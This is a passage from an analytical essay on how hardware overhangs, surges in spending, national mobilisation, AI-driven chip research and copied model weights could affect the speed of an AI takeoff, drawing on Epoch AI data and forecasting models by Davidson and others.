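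| All of OpenAI's chips | 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| All chips of the five developers | 7 times | 10 months | 1.0 month |
| Every running AI chip in the world | 18 times | 15 months | 0.6 months |

The last row is an upper limit that no company could reach through ordinary purchases, though a government could seize or pool chips. Even at that limit, the gain equals a little over a year of progress at the recent rate.

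Contracts make the lower rows of the table harder to reach. About half of Google's AI computation goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore leaves those rented chips out of Google DeepMind's total. Google would have to break agreements with its customers to take them back. Chips that a parent company uses itself are easier to move. Third-party estimates suggest that about half of Meta's computation in mid-2025 went to recommender systems. Meta could therefore roughly double its AI lab's share without needing an outside customer's consent, though its advertising business would suffer.

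Rivals may also refuse to sell. A company that sees the leader pulling away has more reason to keep its chips, unless it has stopped trying to catch up. Renting from many smaller owners avoids that problem but makes large training runs harder. Epoch estimates that more than 60 very large AI data centres, some of them unfinished, account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computation (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

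Geography is less of an obstacle if the leader in AI is American. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power chipmakers have delivered since 2022 is in the United States, compared with about 10% in China.

The leading companies may use up much of this reserve before takeoff. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15–20% of the AI computation in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which their computation quadruples every year while the world's triples. Starting from 20%, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is November 2027, when the two companies would have roughly a third, so a large reserve would remain. Lifland's median is more than two years later, and by then most of the reserve would be gone.

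These totals exclude consumer hardware because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips. Gaming cards have less memory than data-centre chips, and home internet connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of data that training a frontier model requires. Some gaming cards could still run small models or independent experiments. They would matter much more if Byrnes is right that a new paradigm could reach human level on a single gaming chip.

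### Does a later takeoff go faster?

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that part of him expected takeoff to be extremely fast if it came late, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. He also expected the first methods to reach the important thresholds to use computing power inefficiently, presumably leaving large improvements for AI researchers to find.

The AI Futures Model, which he helped build, tends to produce the opposite pattern, in which earlier takeoffs are faster. So does Davidson's model, partly because of the overhang. If powerful AI is easy to build, it arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, which leaves more room to expand.

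The two views are compatible, because the amount of unused hardware depends on why AI arrives late. If the delay is because AI needs enormous training runs, developers will already be using most of the chips they can get when it arrives, so little of the world's huge stock will be unused. But if nobody had the right idea, chips will have accumulated for other purposes, and most of them will be available once someone finds it. Byrnes's proposed algorithm is the extreme case, since a single H100 could train it in about three months. Nearly every AI chip in the world would then be free to run copies.

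A pause in development could also delay AI without a shortage of chips. A common argument against a pause is that chips would accumulate during it and developers would use them all at once when it ended.

If governments banned larger training runs for two years while the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, there would be nine times as many chips when the ban ended. That increase equals just over eleven months of progress at the recent rate, so it would make up almost half of the two-year delay. If researchers also kept improving software during the ban, they could make up most of the rest, because software supplies about half of recent progress. A ban that stopped large runs but allowed everything else would therefore mostly postpone progress, which would then come in a burst after the ban ended.

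Chips would probably accumulate more slowly than that. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud firms leading the construction. Firms are doing much of that spending because they expect better models, so a long ban would make it less attractive, though demand for existing models might sustain some of it. If the stock grew by only half each year, there would be 2.25 times as many chips after two years, worth about four months. A pause that also limited chip production would create little or no overhang.

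The burst might also take some time. The Full Takeoff Model lets the largest training run's share of the world's chips grow at most threefold a year, so developers would need two years to catch up with a ninefold increase. That limit seems too strict for companies that had planned their next run throughout the ban, but they would still have to connect the chips and finish the run.

Whether the burst would shorten takeoff depends on when the pause happens. If the pause ends long before AI can automate much research, the extra chips bring the start of takeoff closer but leave its length about the same. A pause in the middle of takeoff makes takeoff longer overall, but the part after the pause goes faster than it would have otherwise. People would have two more years to prepare for that part but less time to react once it began.

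## Surges of spending and wartime-style mobilisation

A company can get more chips by buying new ones as well as by taking them from other uses, and the world could spend far more on AI than it does. A spending overhang is the gap between what investors and states spend on AI now and what they would spend once convinced of its value. The gap could close quickly, because one impressive demonstration can change their minds within weeks. The effect on takeoff speed depends on how much of the gap is left when takeoff starts and how many chips the extra money can buy.

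### The wake-up rule

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes a "wake-up", a change of mind about AI's economic potential. He argued that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before it could do every job, yet the market for AI chips was worth only about $20 billion a year when he wrote. In the model, the wake-up at 6% automation raises the largest training run's share of the world's chips, and world spending on computation starts to double about every three years.

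The three-year figure is a guess about how fast chip production can grow. Davidson expected demand after the wake-up to exceed what factories could supply, so he ignored how much people would be willing to pay. *Takeoff speeds report* compares industries that have expanded under strong demand. The table converts Davidson's continuous growth rates into yearly ones.

| Industry | Growth per year |
|---|---|
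| Semiconductor revenue, 2012–2020 and 2018–2020 | 6% and 20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, 2011–2021 and 2019–2021 | 15% and 34% |
| Munitions in the Second World War, most countries | 22–57% |
| Munitions in the Second World War, fastest US rate | 123% |
| Davidson's estimate for computation after the wake-up | 25% |

Davidson calls these precedents weakly relevant and would be surprised by growth below 11% or above 49%. Wartime munitions production grew so fast partly because governments refitted existing factories, but a car plant can't be refitted to make advanced chips.

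Davidson multiplied two guesses to cap spending on a single training run at 1% of world output. He first assumed that spending on all computation could reach 10% of world output. Wages are now about 60%, and spending on chips that did the same work might reach a similar share, but he chose a lower figure to allow for the other costs of running AI and for physical bottlenecks. He also assumed that one training run could use at most a tenth of a year's computation, for example 30% of the world's chips for four months. In Cotra's earlier forecasting model, spending on the largest run nearly levelled off at about $200 billion. Davidson assumed faster growth in spending, which, according to Open Philanthropy, brought the forecast date of full automation forward by about two years.

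Davidson worried that the rule was too cautious about chip research. In the model, annual research spending grows faster after the wake-up but never jumps. If cumulative spending has been growing at 5% a year, doubling the annual budget overnight would raise that rate to 10% immediately, whereas faster budget growth takes eight years to do so. In Davidson's data, each doubling of cumulative spending came with about five doublings of efficiency, so the jump would cut the doubling time for efficiency from about 32 months to 16. Davidson was not sure that the field could use so much money well, and the parallel penalty would also apply to the many new researchers.

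### How much of the surge has already happened

Spending has grown much faster than the rule predicts. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The 2026 figure relies partly on forecasts, and the shares of world output are approximate.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Share of world output | Davidson's rule, starting from 2023 |
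|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.15% | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 0.2% | $192 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 0.4% | $239 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 0.7% | $298 billion |

This is fivefold growth in three years, or 72% a year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found almost the same rate, 70%, in company filings.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI, and the totals leave out private companies and most of Asia. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both. It puts AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9% of world output. The United States accounts for $581 billion of this, or 1.8% of US output. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.4% of world output and 2.8% of US output by 2028. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies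 peaked at 2–5% of output.

About half of the surge in spending seems to have happened already, measured on a logarithmic scale from Davidson's starting point to his ceiling. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that AI servers will bring in about $479 billion in 2026. That is 24 times the $20 billion chip market Davidson started from. Reaching his ceiling of 10% of world output, or about $11 trillion, would take another 23-fold increase. The true share is probably somewhat lower than half, because a server contains more than AI chips and its parts have become more expensive.

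Spending this early leaves less room for growth during takeoff and rules out one of Davidson's fastest scenarios, in which a single buyer purchases most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and makes its largest training run a hundred times bigger. Chipmakers were on course to sell as much computing power in 2026 as about 30 million H100s provide. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled again that year, it would end the year with the equivalent of about 7 million H100s. Buying the whole world's output that year would leave it with four to five times that much, a gain equivalent to about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

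It is hard to say whether the wake-up happened when the model predicted. By Davidson's method, AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. AI companies earn a small fraction of that, but firms take years to adopt what AI can already do. Investors have spent heavily before most of the revenue arrived, which fits GATE's assumption of a forward-looking investor better than a rule that spending surges only once AI reaches a threshold.

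### How many chips the money buys

Part of the surge has paid for higher prices instead of more chips. In March 2026, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. Memory has been the worst bottleneck. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise by about 270% during 2026, and that memory of all kinds will take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending. Without those price rises, the companies' capital spending would have been about a third lower for the same amount of memory.

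That is an upper estimate, since companies bought some of the memory before prices peaked. Gartner (2026) forecast a rise of 125% for this type of memory, which would reduce the wasted share to about a quarter. Microsoft's own figures suggest a smaller share. Its planned spending of $190 billion included roughly $25 billion, or 13%, for more expensive components, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026).

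Hyperscalers' spending rose by 87% in 2026, but how much more they bought depends on how much of the spending went on higher prices. If 13% did, they bought about 63% more than in 2025. If a third did, they bought only about 23% more, slightly below Davidson's 25%. Epoch's count of chip sales supports the higher figure, because the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Under Davidson's rule, more chips and better chips together would have given growth of only about 1.6-fold.

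Spending on AI servers will probably keep growing faster than the number of servers in 2027. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% and shipments by 36%, which implies that each server will cost about 40% more, though it will also be more powerful. TrendForce also expects memory to take 68% of cloud companies' capital spending that year, which looks too high. Combined with its forecast of $1.5 trillion in capital spending by nine cloud companies, that share implies about $1 trillion for memory, more than half of the $1.9 trillion that TelecomLead's *WSTS Raises Semiconductor Forecast* gives for all chips.

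Davidson noted in 2023 that AI chip production was also growing fast partly by displacing other chips in existing factories, which can't continue indefinitely. Memory makers have already shifted much of their output to AI in the same way. AI chips and servers take 51% of the main type of memory by capacity in 2026, so their supply could not quite double even if phones and home computers got none. Further growth requires new factories, which take years to build.

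Companies may run short of cash as well as chips. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch's finding that the five largest companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet raised $85 billion that way. But the forecasts Vanguard collected show hyperscalers' spending levelling off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, the surge will stall with much of the overhang still unspent.

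Suppose instead that spending keeps growing by 72% a year and buys chips at constant prices. In Davidson's simplest calculation, three of the four orders of magnitude in takeoff come at 0.4 a year, which takes seven and a half years. The faster spending growth would raise that rate to 0.54 a year for about four and a half years, until spending reached 10% of world output and stopped contributing. The three orders of magnitude would take 6.4 years in total. A surge that lasted throughout takeoff would therefore save about a year, and the ceiling on spending would prevent it from saving much more.

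### What a state can add

A state can command resources as well as buy them. It can order suppliers to fill its contracts first, make rival companies pool their data centres and researchers, and waive permits for construction. In the United States, the main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) describes it as a power to make companies put defence contracts ahead of commercial orders. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a similar priority rating for scarce materials.

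People often propose the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as models for AI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the peak cost of each as a share of US output, counting all of NASA's spending as part of Apollo.

| Effort | Share of US output |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% |
| Apollo, at its peak | 0.8% |
| AI investment in 2026 | 1.8% |
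| All defence spending in 1944 | more than a third |

The share of output that private companies spend on AI is already more than twice the Apollo programme's. Another Manhattan Project would cost about $122 billion a year today, which would raise US AI investment by about a fifth. Even if prices stayed the same, that would buy only a fifth more computation, equivalent to about a month of progress at the recent rate.

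The Second World War is a more extreme precedent. US defence spending rose from under 2% of output in 1940 to more than a third by 1944. A third of today's output would be about 18 times what the country invests in AI, so a state that feared for its survival would have a much larger spending overhang than any investor. But nobody could turn most of that money into chips within a few years. In 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production and had the factories make tanks and aircraft engines. The closest equivalent for chips would be to switch the advanced production still used for phones and home computers to AI chips.

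States have also expanded research quickly. *Takeoff speeds report* finds that US spending on defence research grew by 16% a year from 1950 to 1962. Space research grew by 43% a year from 1954 to 1966, about a 75-fold increase, though from a small base. Davidson assumed that chip research would grow by 19% a year after the wake-up. He did not assume growth as fast as in the space race because the chip industry already spends about $70 billion a year on research and would have to find far more skilled people.

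### How large a national AI project could get

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known at the time, and about two years ahead of the trend. They assume that the government has political support, has enough money, and can bring most private AI computation under one organisation.

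They reach the figure in two ways. In the first, the project spends the same share of output as Apollo did, $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. The chips then run for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak rate, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The second method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumes the project gets nearly all the chips. By the end of 2027, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 operations in 100 days at the same rate of use.

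Expanding the power supply is harder to speed up than buying chips. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas power in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's turbines first in the queue. The 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. The calculation scales power down by the 40% utilisation rate, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power. At full power, the cluster could need up to two and a half times as much.

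Private spending has already overtaken Berg and Ho's estimate for a national project. Chipmakers were on course to have sold more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with about 72% of the delivered computing power in the United States. The US share is about 36 million, a third more than Berg and Ho expected the project to control a year later. Once installed, those chips could do the 100-day run with some to spare. Companies are also investing $581 billion in the US in 2026, more than twice the project's assumed budget.

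American computing power is divided among private companies, and a company with 7 million H100-equivalents has about a fifth of the total. Berg and Ho likewise estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computation, which they called roughly a year's acceleration. That year measures growth in training computation only. At the recent rate of overall progress, a four- or fivefold increase amounts to seven or eight months, and their two-year acceleration to about fourteen months.

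A project of this kind would also face delays that more spending can't remove. A developer normally tests a large training run with a series of smaller ones, each of which has to finish before the next can begin. Berg and Ho think this may be part of the reason GPT-4.5 took longer than expected, and the project they describe would skip almost three orders of magnitude of training compute in about two and a half years. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, might both cause the mobilisation and cut off the chip supply.

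### What governments have done by late 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would start a national AI project around 2026 or 2027. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that a state takeover of research and data centres would not follow even if AI became as powerful and militarily important as Aschenbrenner expects. So far events fit the reply better, though the period he named is not over.

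The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission. When it began in November 2025, the Department of Energy compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But it aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and building more powerful AI is at most a small part of that. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. One, on chip design and manufacturing, could help AI development directly. The $5 billion is less than 1% of what companies are investing in AI in the US this year. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* criticises the programme for having 26 goals when the Manhattan Project had one.

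The government has used its emergency powers, but for other industries. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*) and for oil in October (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). In November the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Pentagon told Cook that those discussions "never happened". Even in the newspaper's account, the aim was to influence who ran Nvidia, and nobody proposed giving its chips to a national project.

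The government has done most to speed up construction through permitting. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Faster permits help all builders equally, so they raise the total supply of computation without concentrating it.

China's government has a longer tradition of directing industry. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China's large technology companies also spend heavily. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among nine cloud companies whose combined capital spending in 2026 TrendForce puts at $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But China has received only about 10% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. If that share held in 2026, pooling every AI chip in the country would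 give a single project about 5 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone may have. Mobilisation could speed up China's leading developer considerably, but it would probably not produce the world's largest training run unless chip supply changed.

### Whether one project would be faster than several

More resources help most when researchers already know what to build. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a crash programme could greatly shorten the time to human-level AI once there is a clear plan for reaching it. By 1942 physicists understood nuclear fission well enough to know roughly what a bomb required, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories to produce fissile material. AI developers are in a similar position if larger training runs and faster software research are enough to reach superintelligence, but if it requires a new paradigm that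 nobody has thought of, a national project might only speed up work on the wrong approach.

Davidson and Houlden's equations give a rough estimate of how much a merger could speed up software progress. A project formed from five equal companies would have five times the researchers and experiment compute of each one. Software progress would be 5^0.6, or about 2.6, times as fast, so the ten doublings of software in the earlier example would take 1.2 months instead of 3.2. Secrecy and bureaucracy would have to slow the project by more than 60% to cancel this gain.

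However, the calculation treats the five companies as if they learned nothing from one another. Ideas spread when researchers publish, change jobs or study a rival's product. If every discovery reached all five companies immediately, each would already be progressing at nearly the pooled pace, and the merger would mainly save them from doing the same experiments five times. The leading company would still gain a larger training run. Companies therefore gain more from merging when they publish less.

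Secrecy would cut the project off from some of the ideas it gets from universities, open-source developers and foreign laboratories. The project might also lose staff, because many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad and some could fail a security check. How much secrecy slows work inside the project depends on the rules for sharing information. Most workers on the Manhattan Project knew only their own part of it, but at Los Alamos Robert Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists be free to discuss the whole problem. A national AI project could do the same, but with a greater risk of leaks.

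A single leadership could also back the wrong approach. When several companies compete, one can pursue an idea that the others reject, and the rest can copy it if it works. A project that puts most of its computation into one training run gives up some of that variety. No one has measured whether this loss outweighs the benefits of pooling in AI research, so pooling could speed up or slow down software progress. It is much clearer that pooling would increase the size of the largest training run.

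Once takeoff has begun, a state has limited time to act. The Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942 to the first test, and Apollo took eight from President Kennedy's announcement to the landing. If most of takeoff happens within a few months, a government that starts building then will finish no new power stations and few new data centres in time. It could still order cloud companies to hand over chips that are already running, so its power to give such orders would matter far more than its budget.

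## AI that speeds up chip design and production

AI could improve chips and help factories make more of them, whereas money and government orders can only change who gets the chips that factories make. More and better chips run more AI, which can then do more of the design and production work, so hardware has its own feedback loops.

### Two loops beside the software loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops involving chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which builds TSMC's most advanced chip-printing machines, and existing factories make better chips as a result. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, along with the mines and suppliers behind them, so the number of chips grows.

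| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing the chips: many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 5 on Earth |

The percentages are very rough and assume that regulation and conflict don't interfere.

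The slowest feedback loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles output. Any improvement in robot design then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

Each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings in chip technology, compared with 1.2 in software. But hardware research needs laboratories, prototypes and test runs as well as thinking, and AI supplies only the thinking. In the kind of equation Davidson and Houlden use, the return falls from five to 1.5 if thinking makes up 30% of the input. If thinking makes up 20%, the return falls to 1 and progress no longer accelerates.

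Chip efficiency and production are both far from their physical limits. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that today's type of chip could become 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that efficiency could improve by six orders of magnitude, based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The limit allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At about ten erasures per 8-bit operation, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, while current chips do about 10^13. For production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold and that solar power could multiply the electricity supply by 3,000. Together, these would allow production to grow by about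 five orders of magnitude, which would take more than ten years even if the stock of chips tripled every year.

Hardware matters most if the software feedback loop is weak. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves by three orders of magnitude and then stalls, after which progress depends on better chips and new factories. They estimate a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance when chip production is included.

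### How the models treat hardware

The Full Takeoff Model includes automated hardware research. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour could speed up this research about a hundredfold with no extra laboratories or machines. At the time, a normal year added about 5% to all the hardware research ever done, so a hundredfold effort would double the total in about ten weeks. If the historical pattern held, that doubling would in principle cut the price of computation by a factor of 32. The model then assumes a delay of about a year before chips can use each advance.

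*GATE* also includes hardware research. When its simulated economy is adding chips very quickly, doubling the rate more than quadruples the cost. But an economy that is rich enough can still buy as many chips as it likes this month, even though the paper gives 1.6 to 2.2 years for building a factory. *GATE* could therefore show new hardware arriving too early in a short takeoff.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Futures Model leaves out both hardware loops. This omission is a main reason Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

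### How long chips, factories and power take

A company can start printing a finished design within weeks if it uses an existing factory process. Each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once, then goes through thousands of steps over months. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* reports, for example, that some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in September 2025 had finished processors but had not yet been packaged.

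Replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that producing as many chips as already existed would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling every year. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that rate doubling it would take under eight months.

Most of the times below for larger projects come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The memory figure comes from the newsletter *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*

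| Project | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Delivery of advanced lithography machines | 12–18 months |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| New memory factory | 2–3 years |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Companies can beat some of these times. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to running.

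Epoch AI expected each tenfold increase in computation to add about a year to lead times, which would soon slow growth. By late 2026 this had not happened. One reason may be that AI could take factory space from other products. The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced packaging* cites an Epoch estimate that the four largest AI chip designers used only 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. If that is right, processor output for AI could grow about eightfold without new factories.

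Packaging and memory have no such reserve, because the same four companies used about 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that TSMC's packaging shortfall should shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, which leaves memory as the bottleneck. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of memory and 55,000 of advanced processors. Memory makers stopped building factories in 2023, when they were losing money. Even an AI that took over memory research tomorrow would have to wait for new factories, and Micron, one of the three main suppliers, expects the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027 and large shipments from its Tongluo site in Taiwan in fiscal 2028.

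Later the limit may be ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which no other company makes. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, puts output at about 70 machines a year, rising to 100 by 2030. ASML has since sped up its expansion and plans to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, according to *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*.

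### What AI has done for chips so far

The best-known and most disputed claim comes from a 2021 paper in *Nature*, in which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learning system, later named AlphaChip, could lay out the blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that it generally did worse than a commercial design tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, published a broader critique in 2024. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method depends on, and had used far less computation.

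Google uses AlphaChip to design layouts for its own AI chips. It reported in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for one generation had 6.2% less wiring than its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires save some power and time, but they do not make a chip 6.2% faster, so the gain is small even by Google's figures.

The claims from 2025 are modest too. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also rewrote kernels, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip. According to DeepMind's paper, ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that his company's models had made parts of its first chip much smaller, but that human designers could have found the same improvements, though some might have taken them another month. Saving an occasional month is useful when a design takes years, but it is far less than a hundredfold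 speed-up of research.

Chipmakers keep their yields (the share of chips that work) secret, so public evidence about factories is even thinner. The most detailed estimate comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, which an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung factory wrote with a lot of help from an AI model. The estimate is that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%. After three years, capacity would be 8–11% higher than otherwise, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

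The engineer's main argument is that learning from failures takes time, even with AI. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only at full volume. AI can analyse each batch much faster, but the next batch still takes months. Factories have usually needed one to two years to get a new process working well. The engineer admits that the figure of 20–30% faster growth is a guess. It covers only the number of wafers, not improvements in chip design.

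Robots would not change this quickly. Leading factories already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, so the engineer expects humanoid robots to add less than 1% to output. They could do more for construction and for suppliers, but the world made only about 16,000 in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) concludes that three years after a huge surge in demand, yearly robot output could clearly reach 1.5–3 million and might reach 5–10 million. The estimate excludes robots that build robots and assumes that people run the expansion.

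AI could direct human workers sooner, as *The industrial explosion* suggests, since that requires no new machines, but it would still need enough workers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt see skilled labour as the main limit on chip manufacturing, while the Samsung engineer thinks AI could train technicians fast enough. Negele and colleagues also doubt that the world's chips will have a cumulative capacity above 10^36 operations by 2034, but that limit is too high to matter here. It is about 300,000 times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could do in a year.

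### One year and three years

Suppose that AI takes over all chip research on the first day of takeoff. After six months, an optimistic estimate, factories switch to a design twice as fast as the one they would otherwise have made. Yields rise from 70% to 80% at the same time, so each wafer gives 14% more working chips. If the stock of computing power would have tripled over the year anyway, it ends the year 1.5 times as large as it would have been. That equals just over two months of progress at the recent rate. These gains only begin after six months, so the hardware loops add nothing to the earlier example, in which software doubles ten times in 3.2 months.

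In a three-year takeoff, AI can go through several chip designs. Suppose each year brings an extra doubling of chip speed on top of the normal trend, and upgraded factories double the number of wafers in the third year.

| | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Better designs for existing factories | From month six | Three rounds |
| Higher yield | From month six | From month six |
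| Upgraded factories | Too late | Third year |
| New leading-edge factories | Too late | Too late at usual speeds |
| Final computing power, if the stock would have tripled yearly | 1.5 times as much | 11 times as much |
| The same, if it would have grown by half each year | 1.2 times as much | 6 times as much |

An elevenfold increase is worth about a year of progress, and a sixfold one about nine months. Most of the gain comes late. After two years, the stock in the faster-growing case is only three times as large as it would otherwise have been. Without the upgraded factories, the final increase falls from elevenfold to sixfold, so better designs matter more than extra wafers. Those designs are also the most doubtful assumption, because a processor that is twice as fast often needs faster memory to be twice as useful, and the industry is short of memory.

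The three-year case could include new factories if AI shortened their construction. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. But a chip factory also needs lithography machines, and ASML would have to make more of them first. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise production from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

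### Going around the chip industry

All these delays come from the way chips are made today. In the review of GATE that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt suggested that very superhuman AI might bypass the semiconductor supply chain, for example through nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule).

Living things show that fast production of some kind is possible. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies can double in about a day, and every new fly has a brain that computes. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that computers that can might take longer to build.

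The Samsung engineer sees no plausible path even to a less radical change, printing circuits in a new way without ASML's machines. The engineer is doubtful partly because each wafer takes months to make, a delay that a technology with faster experiments might avoid. Still, AI would have to invent that technology with existing laboratory equipment, and the first products would compete with chips that thousands of companies have spent decades improving.

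Greenblatt was writing about AI that is already far beyond human ability, and the AI Futures Project's takeoff ends when AI reaches superintelligence. A bypass would therefore mostly speed up what comes after takeoff, unless AI became superhuman at physics and engineering well before it could match people at everything else.

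## Leaked, stolen and copied models

A trained model is a set of files, so another group can run it as soon as it has a copy and enough chips, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. Copying could therefore speed takeoff by letting more groups run frontier models as AI researchers, which would add those groups' chips to the research effort. The leading company might also work faster to stay ahead of them.

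That argument is about the frontier, the best AI that anyone has, but most of the evidence is about followers catching up. A follower that gets the leader's model may jump forward by months, but the best AI in the world is no better than before. Takeoff gets shorter only if the follower then finds something the leader would not have had so soon, or if the leader changes its behaviour.

### What each kind of copying gives the receiver

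| Route | What the receiver gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The leader's own model, possibly before its release | Chips, training data, training methods and experienced staff |
| Accidental leak | The same files, often open to anyone | The same, and most receivers have few chips |
| Open release | The weights, usually with instructions and software | Chips, usually the training data, and often a few months of progress |
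| Distillation | Another model's answers, to use as training data | A good model of its own and chips to train it |

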